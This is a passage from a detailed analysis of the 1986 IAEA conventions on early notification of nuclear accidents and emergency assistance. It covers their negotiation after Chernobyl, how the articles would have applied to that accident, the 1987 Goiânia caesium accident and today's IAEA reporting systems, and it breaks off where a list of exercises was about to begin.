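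The conventions ended up covering only notification and assistance. In August, the American expert welcomed the fact that neither text would in itself require more resources for the IAEA, and Brazil and Belgium also wanted to avoid new costs. Sweden's expert warned that the conventions would still give the agency more work.

The United States wanted countries to be required to report accidents at reactors and at the plants that make, process and store their fuel, whether civilian or military. It also wanted one state, the one in charge of the facility, to be clearly responsible for reporting, but it resisted further commitments. Iran proposed that the article on agreements between neighbours should mention planning for emergencies in advance, and offered to delete the word "emergency" to make this easier to accept. According to Iran's expert, only the American objected, and Iran withdrew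 the proposal.

Several countries that had received Chernobyl's fallout wanted a lower threshold for reporting accidents. Italy first proposed that states should report every significant release, even one that stayed inside their borders. On 14 August, a day before the negotiations ended, Italy, Austria and Switzerland offered a compromise under which a state would also have to report once it took emergency measures to protect its own population. The Swiss expert argued that the wind could change, and that an early warning would let neighbours prepare and counter speculation in the press. Opponents replied that the Board had asked only for an agreement on accidents "with possible transboundary effects".

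The proposal failed. Under it, Moscow would have had to warn other countries about Chernobyl by the afternoon of 27 April, when buses began evacuating Pripyat. The wording the experts adopted would have set much the same deadline, since Izrael predicted at about that time that other countries would detect the fallout. But his prediction was in a secret report, and the evacuation of a town is much harder to hide or explain away.

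The Dutch expert pointed out that the adopted trigger lets the government responsible for the accident judge whether a release may reach another country and whether it would matter there. He accepted the text on the understanding that an accident requiring extensive protective measures at home would count. Italy declined to join the consensus on this article and reserved its position until the special session. Switzerland, Portugal and Canada asked for a clearer trigger, leaving the Board or the General Conference to clarify it.

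Developing countries had no single position on the details. Côte d'Ivoire, speaking for the African states and for the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, welcomed both texts. Argentina's expert thought the Assistance Convention resembled a commercial service contract and protected the helpers more than the country they were helping. Malaysia had difficulty with the legal immunities for foreign teams, which its own law would not normally allow. The American expert, however, said accepting the provisions on immunities and claims would make it easier for his government to offer help.

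The drafters dealt with this conflict by letting states opt out of the provisions on immunities, claims and dispute settlement. They did not add a general article on reservations. Egypt's expert warned that this omission would cause arguments later, because ordinary treaty law still allows reservations compatible with a treaty's purpose, and the parties would have to agree on what that purpose was. The opt-outs made it easier to agree on the Assistance Convention, but a government in an emergency may have to check which protections apply between it and each country offering help.

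### Accidents with nuclear weapons

A dispute about nuclear weapons came closest to wrecking the Notification Convention. On 11 August, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed that states should report any nuclear accident that could matter for safety in another country, whatever its cause. Iran also submitted a version that explicitly named nuclear weapons and weapon tests. China, too, wanted all accidents covered.

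The United States refused. Its expert cited national security and said that weapons accidents and the hazards of weapons testing were not serious enough to need detailed obligations. India's expert replied that if safety precautions made such accidents as unlikely as the nuclear powers maintained, those powers would have almost nothing to report. The expert added that nobody wanted their secrets, because a neighbour needed only to know at once that an accident had happened. This seems right for a bare warning, but the convention also requires details of the facility or activity involved and the material released, which a military might well want to keep secret.

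Iran's expert said that the same two countries had blocked both the explicit and the general version, and Australia's expert also said that two nuclear powers had opposed the broadest coverage. Neither expert named the countries. One was clearly the United States, but it is unclear from the closing statements whether the other was Britain or the Soviet Union.

Supporters of full coverage then tried a weaker formula, under which states would promise not to act against the convention's purposes when other kinds of accident happened, but this also failed. On the evening of 14 August, the experts still had no agreement. Iran had said it would block consensus, and Spain had repeatedly said it would not join such a convention.

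The next morning several experts, including Iran's, asked van Gorkom to try once more. He and the chairman of the working group consulted the nuclear powers and the governments that had made proposals, and they came back with a new one-sentence article saying that states "may notify" others of accidents the convention does not otherwise cover. The American expert said that until the day before, his instructions had been to oppose any reference to weapons, even an implicit one. Washington had now authorised him to accept this article. The final meeting opened at 4.30 that afternoon, and less than two hours later the experts had approved both conventions.

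Legally, the new article adds almost nothing, because a state is always free to warn its neighbours. Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat it as a real obligation. India's expert called the conventions flawed from the start and said that some countries would do as they liked while the rest had to follow the new rules. Still, the article gave the nuclear powers an occasion to make public promises. Van Gorkom appealed to them to do so at the special session, and Szasz (1986), in *International Atomic Energy Agency*, records statements by all five that they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities. China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) repeated China's promise in writing on 24 November.

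The supporters of full coverage also gained a binding provision. The convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and Austria's expert noted that this included every military nuclear facility and activity except weapons and weapon tests. According to Switzerland's expert, no multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities before.

France's expert regretted that the convention did not cover all accidents, but also said that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that could endanger their national security. A wide duty to notify with that exception might have produced fewer warnings than a narrower duty without it.

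### Who pays for the damage

Two kinds of liability came up in Vienna. The Assistance Convention deals with claims for injury or damage that a foreign team might cause while helping. Neither convention deals with the much larger cost of the harm that fallout causes in other countries.

Luxembourg, which had no nuclear plants but was next to one of the largest in the world, wanted whoever caused the contamination to pay. Its expert objected in particular that the Assistance Convention allows a country whose accident has contaminated a neighbour to charge that neighbour for the help it sends. He said that his government was therefore very unlikely to sign. Austria's expert regretted that the texts left out the responsibility of states and called compensation for victims abroad particularly urgent. West Germany could not get agreement even to say in the preamble that states were responsible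 for running their nuclear activities safely.

Gorbachev did raise the subject of damage. In his letter to Blix, he wrote that governments had paid too little attention to the material, moral and psychological damage from nuclear accidents. In the translation that Thatcher received, he was more definite and called for a legal system to deal with such damage. In both versions, however, he next demanded an end to attempts to use accidents to increase tension between states, and he did not offer to pay anyone. The Soviet expert did not mention compensation in his closing statements in August.

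Leaving liability for damage out of the treaties probably saved more time than any other decision. To write a rule on it, the experts would have had to decide which losses counted, including those from food bans that only some governments had imposed. The rule would also have needed the consent of the country that would have owed the most. Treaties on nuclear liability already existed, but the Eastern bloc had largely stayed out of them.

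The speed of the negotiations disadvantaged the countries that had suffered losses. They gained a right to be warned of the next accident but no new right to compensation for Chernobyl. Australia's expert tried to limit the harm by stating that the omission did not weaken existing international law, under which states must make sure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of others. The statement preserved a legal argument for later use but did not provide any compensation.

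### Two texts, three consents and provisional application

Splitting the subject into two treaties kept disagreement over one from delaying the other. By mid-August, Australia's expert described the Assistance Convention as settled, while delegates were still arguing about which accidents the Notification Convention should cover. Luxembourg could reject the terms for assistance and still support warnings. But the split also led to inconsistency. Argentina's expert pointed out that the same drafters had described a nuclear accident differently in the two texts, and that the Notification Convention's version departed from the IAEA's own definitions. Having two treaties also allowed a state to commit to warnings without committing to assistance, although few seem to have done so, judging by the number of parties to each treaty today.

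Both conventions needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a signature counted as full consent unless the state said otherwise. Argentina's expert objected that silence could create obligations, and called the low number a worrying sign of the interests behind the conventions. These rules brought the Notification Convention into force quickly, although two of the first three states to consent had no nuclear power plants. Requiring the main nuclear states to join first would have made its entry into force more meaningful, but would have delayed it.

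Provisional application was meant to cover the period before the conventions became binding. In the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document of the Special Session* (1986), the governments' representatives in Vienna appealed to every signatory that the conventions did not yet bind to apply them "whenever possible". Blix told members in a circular (IAEA, 1986) that several states had declared themselves willing. This was quick and needed no further negotiation, but each government decided for itself, so a neighbour had to find out which states had made the promise before it could count on a warning.

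According to Hansard, the British energy secretary told Parliament that fifty-eight states had signed by 24 November, 212 days after the accident. The Notification Convention had then been in force for four weeks. The Assistance Convention also needed the consent of three states to take effect, and it did not get the third until late January. Warning a neighbour requires little more than an office and a telephone, but governments that accepted the whole Assistance Convention had to give foreign teams immunity from arrest and taxes and take over claims against them. Some probably needed time to change their laws first.

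## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and how fast

An official whose country has just had a nuclear accident needs seven of the Notification Convention's seventeen articles. These determine whether the convention covers the accident, whom to warn, what to tell them and which office should send the warning. Most of the other articles deal with joining, amending or leaving the treaty.

### From the accident to the message

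Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers six kinds of facility and activity, whoever owns them: nuclear reactors "wherever located", other plants in the nuclear fuel cycle, radioactive waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes for medicine, industry, farming and research, and radioisotope power sources in spacecraft. The lawyer Berthold Moser explains in a 1989 commentary, included in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), that the duty to report always falls on the state, even if a private company runs the plant. For a private ship or aircraft, it falls on the country of registration, and for a satellite, on the country that launched it.

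Under Article 2, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every country that the accident affects or may affect of the accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then "promptly" send them further information. The state can send both messages to other countries directly or through the IAEA. Article 4 requires the IAEA to pass the first message immediately to all parties, all its own members and any other country at risk. Moser recommends that the state also contact countries at risk directly in urgent cases.

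Governments that don't speak to each other can comply by reporting through the IAEA in Vienna, without contacting each other directly. According to Verdragenbank, Iraq and Saudi Arabia declared when they joined that they were not entering into any relationship with Israel, and Israel replied that it would treat them the same way.

Article 5 lists the further information the state must send, most of it useful to a neighbour's weather service and health authorities. The list covers the facility involved, the cause, the weather, radiation measurements, any protective measures outside the site, and the composition, amount and effective height of the release. The height affects how far the wind will carry the release. The state has to send only the data it has at the time, with updates at suitable intervals. Recipients may freely use any information not provided in confidence.

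Article 6 requires a state that is already providing information under Article 2 to respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable", when an affected party asks for more information or for consultations. On a literal reading, it doesn't oblige a government that has told its neighbours nothing to answer their questions, though that government may be breaking Article 2.

Under Article 7, each party must name its responsible authorities and a *point of contact*, the office that sends and receives warnings at any hour. The IAEA keeps the list. East Germany named its radiation protection board for both roles on the day it signed, according to the IAEA's *Reservations/Declarations*. The need for a named contact was evident in April 1986, when a Swedish diplomat in Moscow had to try three Soviet offices in turn and learned nothing from any of them.

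### The trigger

A state has to report an accident at one of these facilities only if it also meets the other conditions in Article 1. A release of radioactive material must have occurred or be "likely to occur". The release must have crossed a border, or be one that "may" do so, and the cross-border release must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

Under this wording, a release must be at least probable, but it need only be possible that the release will cross a border and endanger another country. Read literally, this is a low threshold, and a burning reactor upwind of a border would meet it before any instrument abroad detected a rise in radiation.

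Article 1 gives no number for "significance", either as a dose or as an amount of radioactivity, and the convention appoints nobody to decide. In practice the government that had the accident decides, usually before anyone else has data. Doses from Chernobyl were only 1 or 2 millisieverts even in the more exposed parts of the rest of Europe, so under this test a lawyer for Moscow could have argued that the fallout never mattered for safety there. The neighbours' best reply would have been to point to the words "could be", which make the test depend on what seemed possible at the time rather than on the doses people eventually received.

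In a message to the Senate, President Reagan (1987) wrote that he had proposed a convention on accidents with "significant transboundary effects". The final text is broader because it also covers accidents that might have such effects. But a government guided by the original proposal might wait for proof of serious effects abroad before reporting anything.

Some governments wanted to drop the condition about borders. When Italy ratified in 1990, it repeated its 1986 complaint that states should report every accident, including those with only domestic consequences. Saudi Arabia had said the same when it joined in 1989. These declarations record the disagreement but don't change what other states must report.

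*Cherobyl* [sic], a note in an American law journal, recommended amending the convention to cover lesser incidents as well as accidents. The Leningrad accident of 1975 offers some support for this, because Chernobyl's managers never heard about it. But a duty to report incidents would produce many more messages, most of them about events that could never harm a neighbouring country, and serious warnings might become easier to overlook.

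### What "forthwith" requires

"Forthwith" means at once, but the convention sets no deadline in hours. It also does not say when the duty to notify begins. Article 2 applies "in the event of an accident", which could mean from the moment of the accident or from the moment the government learns of it. If the duty begins with the accident, plant managers who mislead their ministry put their country in breach without the government's knowledge. If it begins when the government learns of the accident, a government gains time when its own officials report slowly, and no article obliges states to make operators report to them quickly.

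Splitting the report into two messages limits delay. The first needs only the accident's nature, time and place, so a government can't reasonably hold it back until it knows the cause, the severity or the amount released.

### Weapons and the promises of the nuclear powers

Article 1 covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons or weapon tests. A government may therefore have to warn other countries if the reactor of one of its nuclear submarines leaks, but only the optional Article 3 applies if a warhead on the same submarine breaks open. Moser points out that Article 3 mentions only notification, not the detailed information that governments must provide after a reactor accident.

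The five nuclear-weapon states made voluntary promises in 1986 to fill this gap. Britain declared when it signed in 1986, and again when it ratified in 1990, that it "would in practice notify" the IAEA and affected states of an accident to military facilities or equipment with consequences abroad.

Lawyers and governments have treated these promises as more than courtesies. Three members of the IAEA's legal office, writing in the same volume as Moser, say the five accepted an "obligation" to report all accidents. Egypt and Sri Lanka declared on joining that they read Article 1 in the light of the promises. India went further, saying that the promises were why it had ratified a convention with "serious and inherent defects". It added that it gave public declarations of state policy the same validity as other international commitments.

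This makes a broken promise more embarrassing, since other governments have recorded that they relied on it. But India's view of public declarations doesn't bind China, whose Resident Representative to the IAEA promised notice only "on a voluntary basis". It is safer for a neighbour to assume that it will probably hear about a weapons accident it could detect anyway, but can't count on hearing about any other.

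### The convention applied to 26 April 1986

If the convention had been in force and the Soviet Union had been a party when Reactor 4 exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the duty to report would, on a strict reading, have arisen immediately. The reactor was clearly a facility under Article 1, and the explosion released radioactive material at once. But nobody in Moscow knew enough at that point to carry out the duty.

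The plant director's reassuring first report put radiation at 3.6 roentgens an hour, more than 100,000 times the natural level, so even that report indicated a release. But it contained no sign that the material might leave the country, and the nearest foreign borders, those of Poland and Romania, were more than 400 km away.

The border between Soviet Ukraine and Soviet Belarus was much closer, less than 20 km from the plant. Both republics had their own seats at the United Nations and joined the convention in their own names. On a literal reading, Ukraine would have had to warn Belarus and the IAEA within hours, though Moscow would surely have called this an internal matter.

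Leaving Belarus aside, a government acting in good faith would have sent the first short notice on the morning of 26 April, because a reactor fire of unknown size "may" send material a long way. A reluctant government could have defended its silence until about 7 a.m. on 27 April, when its commission reported how serious the accident was. It could then have claimed for a few more hours that the fallout would stay inside the Soviet Union, but not after Izrael predicted early that afternoon that other countries would detect it. The duty to notify would therefore have arisen no later than 36 hours after the explosion, making the announcement at 68 hours at least 32 hours late. The announcement would also have been inadequate, because it omitted the time of the accident and because a television bulletin is not a notice to the IAEA or to the countries at risk.

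A determined government could have found further ways to delay. Izrael had predicted that others would detect the material, but not that it would matter for their safety, so officials could have asked for several days of measurements before deciding. They could also have sent the short notice and then claimed that the details were not yet available. By 28 April the Politburo knew about the evacuation of Pripyat and the cloud over Vilnius, so withholding these details would have broken Article 5. But Sweden could not have proved this at the time, because the notes of the Politburo meeting were secret.

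### The European Community's rule and other alternatives

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted its own system, in which a government's decision to act triggers the duty to report. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements* (1987), a member that decides on widespread measures to protect its public in a radiological emergency must immediately inform the members at risk and the European Commission, the Community's executive. It must say what it is doing and why, and it should announce its intention beforehand whenever possible. This resembles the compromise that Italy, Austria and Switzerland failed to get into the Notification Convention.

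The decision, which is still in force, also covers countries that receive the fallout. A member that detects dangerous radioactivity and takes widespread measures must report, even if the accident happened elsewhere. Members that receive a warning must tell the Commission how they have responded and keep sending it measurements of food, drinking water and the environment. West Germany had called for something similar when it signed the Notification Convention in 1986, declaring that affected neighbours should also exchange information. The Commission forwards what it receives to all the other members. Members must also regularly test the procedures for sending information, which the Notification Convention does not require. The system is called Ecurie (EU Monitor, *Besluit 1987/600*).

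Like that compromise, the Community's rule would have made Moscow report on 27 April because of the evacuation of Pripyat. The secret order for buses the evening before might have counted as an intention to act. But under this rule, a government that wants to avoid reporting can delay protecting its own people. The rule also fails if the wind carries all the radioactive material abroad and the government takes no measures at home. The Notification Convention still applies in that case, and the decision leaves members' duties under other agreements intact. The decision also lets members withhold details for reasons of national security.

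A numeric threshold would leave less to judgement, but how well it works depends on what it measures. The plant's instruments at Chernobyl greatly understated the radiation, yet even their reading would have exceeded any sensible limit for the site. A threshold for doses abroad would have worked much less well. If the drafters had set it at 5 millisieverts, for example, Moscow could have argued afterwards that it had no duty to warn the rest of Europe. Nobody could have predicted such doses on the first day either, because nobody knew how much radioactive material had escaped.

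A fixed deadline would help most with the first message. A 24-hour deadline would have expired at 1:23 a.m. on 27 April, when Moscow still had mostly reassuring reports, so it might have reported that the fire was out and that staff were cooling the core. Even a misleading notice would have been valuable, because it would probably have led Swedish staff to check their instruments on Sunday instead of Monday.

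Other states could also have a right to demand answers. Under a stronger version of Article 6, any party that measured unusual radioactivity could ask any other party whether it had had an accident and get a yes or no within a few hours. This would have brought the Soviet announcement forward only slightly, because Sweden did not start asking until 28 April. A right to answers would have been more useful in the following weeks, when foreign governments were guessing at the number of deaths.

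| Rule | When Moscow would have had to report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notification Convention, applied in good faith | Morning of 26 April | Relies on the government's judgement |
| Notification Convention, applied reluctantly | Early afternoon of 27 April at the latest | Room to dispute whether the release matters abroad |
| European Community's 1987 decision | 27 April, on deciding to evacuate Pripyat | A government can postpone evacuation |
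| Radiation limit at the site | Morning of 26 April | Depends on instruments and honest staff |
| 24 hours after the explosion | 1:23 a.m. on 27 April | The first notice may be wrong |
| Answer on demand | 28 April | Another country must first notice something |

A negotiator can combine these approaches. A site limit with a 24-hour deadline would have covered the first day at Chernobyl better than either the convention or the Community's rule, and a right to demand answers could have dealt with the later secrecy. But each addition would have given some government another reason to object in August 1986.

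Changing the convention now would be slow. A majority of the parties (now 67 states) must ask for a conference, and two-thirds of all parties (88) must adopt the amendment. Even then, it would bind only the states that accepted it. Neighbours can get stricter terms sooner by making their own agreements, which Article 9 encourages. Britain made such agreements with Norway and Denmark in 1987 and already had one with France from 1983, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1988).

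### When a state stays silent

The convention sets no penalty, such as a fine or suspension, for a state that fails to report, and it gives no institution the job of judging whether a party has complied. A wronged party can raise a dispute under Article 11, but it must first consult the other side. If they haven't settled the dispute within a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. If they choose arbitration and can't agree within six months on how to organise it, either can ask the president of the Court or the UN Secretary-General to appoint the arbitrators. Eighteen months could therefore pass before anyone is appointed to hear the case. The process might establish that a government should have warned its neighbours, but too late for a warning to be useful.

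Even this procedure can't be used against four of the five nuclear-weapon states, because all but Britain have opted out of it, according to Verdragenbank. The Soviet Union announced its opt-out on the day it signed. A state that opts out can't use the procedure against others either. In the European Community, by contrast, the Commission could take a member state to the Community's own court for ignoring the 1987 decision.

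Neighbours' radiation monitors therefore put more pressure on a government to report an accident than courts do. Article 8 adds a little to this pressure. It covers parties that have no nuclear activities of their own and border a country with an active nuclear programme that has not joined the convention. If such a party asks, the IAEA must study whether and how to set up a suitable radiation monitoring system. The article doesn't specify who would pay for the equipment.

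## Requesting and giving emergency help

At 8:10 on the morning after the Soviet announcement, an officer from the Soviet embassy in Bonn arrived without an appointment at the Atomforum, West Germany's nuclear industry association. According to Time, he asked whether the Germans knew anyone who could advise his country on putting out a graphite fire. Sweden's nuclear authority received a similar request the same day.

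### What Moscow accepted in 1986

Friedrich Zimmermann, West Germany's interior minister, offered Moscow whatever expertise and equipment it needed, according to *1985*, an Otago Daily Times news report that, despite its title, dates from the days after the accident. The White House also offered help, which Moscow politely declined, saying it had the means to deal with the situation. *Physicians' reaction to Chernobyl explosion*, an article in an American medical journal, records that the Soviet government at first refused technical help from many other countries too.

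The Soviet Union accepted medical help almost immediately. On 29 April Robert Gale, a bone marrow specialist in Los Angeles, offered as chair of the International Bone Marrow Transplant Registry to help treat people exposed to radiation. Moscow accepted on 1 May.

Time attributed the general reluctance to Moscow's wish to pretend that not much had happened. Another reason was probably that foreign engineers, unlike foreign doctors, would see the plant and its flawed design. Gale's offer may also have been easier to accept because it came from a medical registry rather than from the American government.

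Even a request for advice revealed information about the accident that Moscow had not published. The Atomforum's spokesman told reporters that if the graphite was burning, the core had almost certainly melted and released enormous amounts of radiation.

### The procedure under the Assistance Convention

The Soviet Union consented to the Assistance Convention on 23 December 1986 and became one of its first four parties, along with Norway, Ukraine and Belarus. The convention's text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (2019), sets out the steps from the first call for help to the departure of the foreign team.

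Under Article 2, a party may ask for help from any other party, directly or through the IAEA, and from the IAEA itself or another international organisation. It can ask even if the accident happened elsewhere, for example in a country upwind. The requesting state must specify the scope and type of help it needs and, where practicable, give the helper enough information to judge whether it can help. If the requesting state doesn't yet know what it needs, it can work this out with the helper. It can also ask another country to treat patients or take people in temporarily.

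A party that receives a request must reply promptly, though the article sets no deadline, and state what it could offer and on what terms. It may refuse, but the requesting state then at least knows to try elsewhere.

The IAEA acts mainly as a broker. It must pass a request for help on to countries and organisations that, according to its information, may have the necessary resources. If the requesting state wishes, the IAEA also coordinates the international help. It can contribute resources it has set aside for the purpose, including for a first assessment of the accident. The IAEA owes these duties to all its member states, even those that haven't joined the convention.

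Once a team arrives, Article 3 puts the requesting state in overall charge of the work on its territory. In consultation with that state, the helper names someone to keep immediate control of the people and equipment it sent. The requesting state must protect them and, as far as it can, provide local facilities. The helper keeps ownership of its equipment, and the requesting state must ensure its return. Under Article 11, either side can ask in writing, after consultation, to end the assistance.

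### Costs, immunities and claims

Under Article 7, the helper decides whether to charge for its help. It must consider the type of accident, where it began, and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If the helper wants repayment, the requesting state must cover its costs promptly, though the helper can later waive or postpone repayment. The United States declared when it ratified the convention that it may expect repayment unless it says otherwise, according to Verdragenbank. Luxembourg had objected that a country could contaminate a neighbour and then charge it for help, but it joined in 2000.

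Article 8 protects foreign staff from arrest and legal proceedings over what they do as part of their duties, and exempts them from taxes on that work. These protections apply only to staff whose names the helper has given to the requesting state and whom that state has accepted. The helper's equipment is exempt from taxes and seizure. The staff must obey local law and stay out of the country's domestic affairs.

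Under Article 10, the requesting state can't sue the helper for damage that a foreign team causes while helping, and it must handle and pay any claims that others bring. It must also pay compensation if members of the team die or are injured, or if reusable equipment is lost or damaged. The only general exception is for wilful misconduct. For example, if a foreign crew carelessly crashed a truck into a house, the requesting state would have to deal with the owner's claim.

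States may opt out of the specific immunities in Article 8 and of the rules on claims. They can also keep the rules on claims but exclude gross negligence. About twenty parties have rejected the immunities as a whole. They can also opt out of arbitration and court proceedings, as under the Notification Convention. The declarations in Verdragenbank show how differently governments have used these options:

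| State | Immunities and tax exemptions | Claims against helpers | Arbitration or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Germany | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Russia | Accepts | Accepts | Opts out |
| China | Accepts | Excludes gross negligence | Opts out |
| United States | Applies the other state's opt-outs in return | Applies the other state's opt-outs in return | Opts out |
| Britain | Accepts as far as the other state does, with limits on tax | Accepts | Accepts |
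| Canada | Opts out | Opts out | Accepts |
| France, India | Opts out | Opts out | Opts out |

Suppose an American team helped after a reactor accident in France and injured a bystander. France would owe the team the privileges "necessary" for its work, but because of its opt-outs, France wouldn't have to grant the specific immunity from its courts or take over the bystander's claim. A French team in the United States would be in the same position, because the United States applies France's opt-outs in return. The two governments could agree on better terms, but unless they did so beforehand, they would be negotiating during the emergency.

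Some objections faded after the negotiations. Malaysia's expert had found the immunities difficult in 1986, but Malaysia accepted them a year later and opted out only of the procedure for settling disputes.

### Goiânia, 1987

The convention's first test was an accident in Brazil that did not involve a reactor, seven months after the convention entered into force. A private clinic in Goiânia, a city of about a million people, had moved to new premises around the end of 1985 and left a radiotherapy machine behind without telling the licensing authority. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reports that by 13 September 1987, two men looking for scrap had removed the part of the machine that held 93 grams of radioactive caesium chloride. One of them pierced the capsule with a screwdriver, and on 18 September they sold the pieces to a junkyard.

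That night the junkyard's manager saw the material glowing blue and thought it might be valuable or supernatural. Friends and relatives came to look. Some took home fragments the size of rice grains, and others daubed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. When people fell ill, doctors diagnosed food allergies or a tropical disease. On 28 September the manager's wife, convinced that the powder was the cause, took what was left by bus to the city's health department and told a doctor it was killing her family.

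The next morning, a physicist who happened to be visiting the city borrowed a radiation meter from a uranium prospecting office. It went off the scale while he was still some distance from the health department, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the department just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

Brazil's nuclear energy commission, CNEN, learned of the accident at 3 p.m. that day. The leader of its first team flew in from Rio de Janeiro, more than 1,300 km away, and arrived at 12:30 the next morning. By 3 October CNEN and the local authorities had the main contaminated sites under control. Staff eventually checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, of whom 129 had caesium inside their bodies. Twenty people needed hospital treatment. Four of them died, including the manager's wife and a six-year-old girl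 who had handled the powder while eating.

Brazil informed the IAEA soon after discovering the accident and requested help under the convention. Nine countries responded, some through the agency, some directly and some both ways, according to the IAEA's *Radiation sources*:

- Through the IAEA, Brazil received American medical experts, radiation monitoring equipment from France, West Germany, Hungary, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain, and the agency's own experts and dosimeters, which measure the dose a person receives.
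- Argentina, France, West Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States sent other experts and equipment directly.

Brazil's doctors also expected to run out of Prussian Blue, a drug that helps the body get rid of caesium, and asked a research institute in West Germany for more.

The Goiânia accident was a much better test of the IAEA's role as broker than of the convention's legal terms. Brazil had signed the convention but didn't ratify it until December 1990, so it was not yet bound by the rules on immunities and claims. Of the nine helpers, only Hungary and the Soviet Union were already parties, although the Netherlands had promised to apply most of the convention provisionally. The helpers came anyway, which suggests that after a small accident with obvious victims, governments may need a place to send requests more than they need binding terms.

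Brazil did not ask Gale's centre in Los Angeles for help until about 30 days after its radiation accident, two or three weeks after doctors had recognised the radiation injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This is a new era in medicine*. Gale and colleagues from the United States and the Soviet Union set off within hours of the request, with donated drugs and equipment worth millions of dollars.

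Gale credited the international response with helping to save eight lives, two of them through GM-CSF, an experimental hormone that stimulates the bone marrow. He said it had come too late for the four who died. The IAEA called the drug's results questionable. Four of the eight patients who received it died, while two others with very high radiation doses and severe bone marrow damage survived without it. The agency thought the dosage and timing might have been wrong. An earlier request might therefore have helped, but there were too few cases to know.

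The most useful foreign help may have come before the Goiânia accident. One of the physicians sent there had studied how to manage radiation accidents for three months on an IAEA fellowship, which he or she had finished only several months earlier. The IAEA also judged that Brazil's institutes could manage the accident. A country without such institutes would have depended far more on how quickly foreign teams arrived.

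### Registering teams and equipment in advance

CNEN's lessons from the accident show where the arrangements fell short. CNEN wanted international organisations to consider keeping a record of available radiological equipment and a set of instruments ready to ship. It also wanted customs rules that made it easier to import and return equipment, and instruments that could withstand heat and humidity.

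The convention already required a record of this kind. Under Article 2, parties must tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts, equipment and materials they could offer and on what financial terms. But the article sets no deadline or format. If the IAEA doesn't know who has a suitable instrument or a doctor trained in radiation injuries, it has to ask one government after another while patients wait. The requesting state may also not know what it could ask for.

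The IAEA now maintains the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). States register qualified experts, equipment and materials they are willing to provide on request, as the IAEA's *International assistance* explains. The entries cover specific tasks, such as decontaminating buildings, analysing soil and food, or estimating a patient's radiation dose. The IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* says that parties can meet their obligations under the convention by registering. The network can also pass advice to people at the scene, so a state may get help without admitting a foreign team.

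RANET dates from 2000, thirteen years after the Goiânia accident, according to Gulf Today (2024). The IAEA reported that Brazil itself later became the 36th country to register as a helper. By March 2024, 43 countries had registered, about a third of the convention's parties. Many of the others may have little to offer, but the low number still limits the options for a country that needs unusual help or help from nearby.

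Registration doesn't guarantee help either. The United Arab Emirates has registered radiation surveys, laboratory analysis, medical support and advice on nuclear installations, which two hospitals, its nuclear operator and other organisations would provide. Other countries can request any of these, but the UAE government must still approve each mission, so RANET makes it faster to find a helper without speeding up the government's decision.

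### Why governments hesitate to ask

A government that asks for help admits that its accident is serious and that it can't cope alone. It may also worry about revealing secrets, paying for the help, or losing control over the response.

The convention deals best with control and cost. The requesting state directs the work, can accept or reject the people to whom it must grant the convention's specific immunities, and can ask for the mission to end. It may get help free of charge. Article 6 requires both sides to protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance. Helpers must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about their work. This does not give the requesting state a veto, and engineers will still remember what they saw of a damaged reactor.

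Other terms make states more willing to send help but less willing to request it. Foreign teams are safer if they are immune from local courts and the host pays for their mistakes, but the host may see this as giving up the right to hold foreigners responsible. The opt-outs let each government decide how much of this protection to accept, though fewer teams may be willing to help a state that rejects it. Brazil received foreign teams in 1987 and later ratified the convention without opting out of anything.

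These terms would probably not have changed Moscow's answer to the American offer in April 1986. Moscow didn't cite cost or legal liability, and it had strong reasons to keep foreign engineers away from an RBMK. Brazil had much less to hide, since the radioactive source came from an abandoned clinic, and a country contaminated by another country's reactor would have even less. The convention is therefore likely to work better for lost radioactive sources and for countries downwind than for a government whose own reactor has exploded.

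## Running the warning system and its record since 1986

To warn other countries of a nuclear accident or to ask for help with one, a government now contacts the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which the agency set up in 2005. According to the IAEA's October 2024 article *From Preparedness to Resilience*, the Centre has 29 permanent experts, works around the clock and can call on more than 200 other staff in a major emergency.

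### How a warning travels

A plant's operator first informs the national authorities. The country's point of contact then logs in to a restricted website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), and fills in a form, which alerts the Centre. Once the message is on the site, officials in other countries receive it within seconds. The Centre switches to full emergency operation if the report meets certain criteria, such as a nuclear power plant having declared an emergency. Governments and international organisations choose who has access to USIE. According to an IAEA fact sheet, users need two-factor authentication and the system encrypts what they send. By October 2024, USIE had over 1,500 users from 173 member states and 21 international organisations.

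On 1 January 2024, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Ishikawa prefecture at 07:10 Universal Time. Just over an hour later, the Centre's duty manager received a message through USIE that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. At midday Japan reported that all its plants were operating normally. This slightly overstated their condition, since the operator of the Shika plant in Ishikawa later reported damaged transformers and leaking oil. No radioactive material had escaped from the site.

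After the first message, other countries have to work out what a release means for them. The World Meteorological Organization forecasts where the wind will carry it. The IAEA turns technical data from the plant into simple diagrams of the reactor's condition. A shared map, the International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS), shows radiation readings in colours that indicate whether people should leave or stay indoors. By June 2025, 54 states were routinely sharing readings through it, according to an IAEA report on the preceding year. In 1986, the drafters dropped an article on sharing measurements. IRMIS now serves much the same purpose, but only for governments that choose to take part.

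### What the exercises test

The IAEA tests the system in exercises called ConvEx, short for Convention Exercise. Level 1 checks whether messages get through, level 2 practises particular tasks, and level 3 simulates a whole emergency. These are some of the recent ones:

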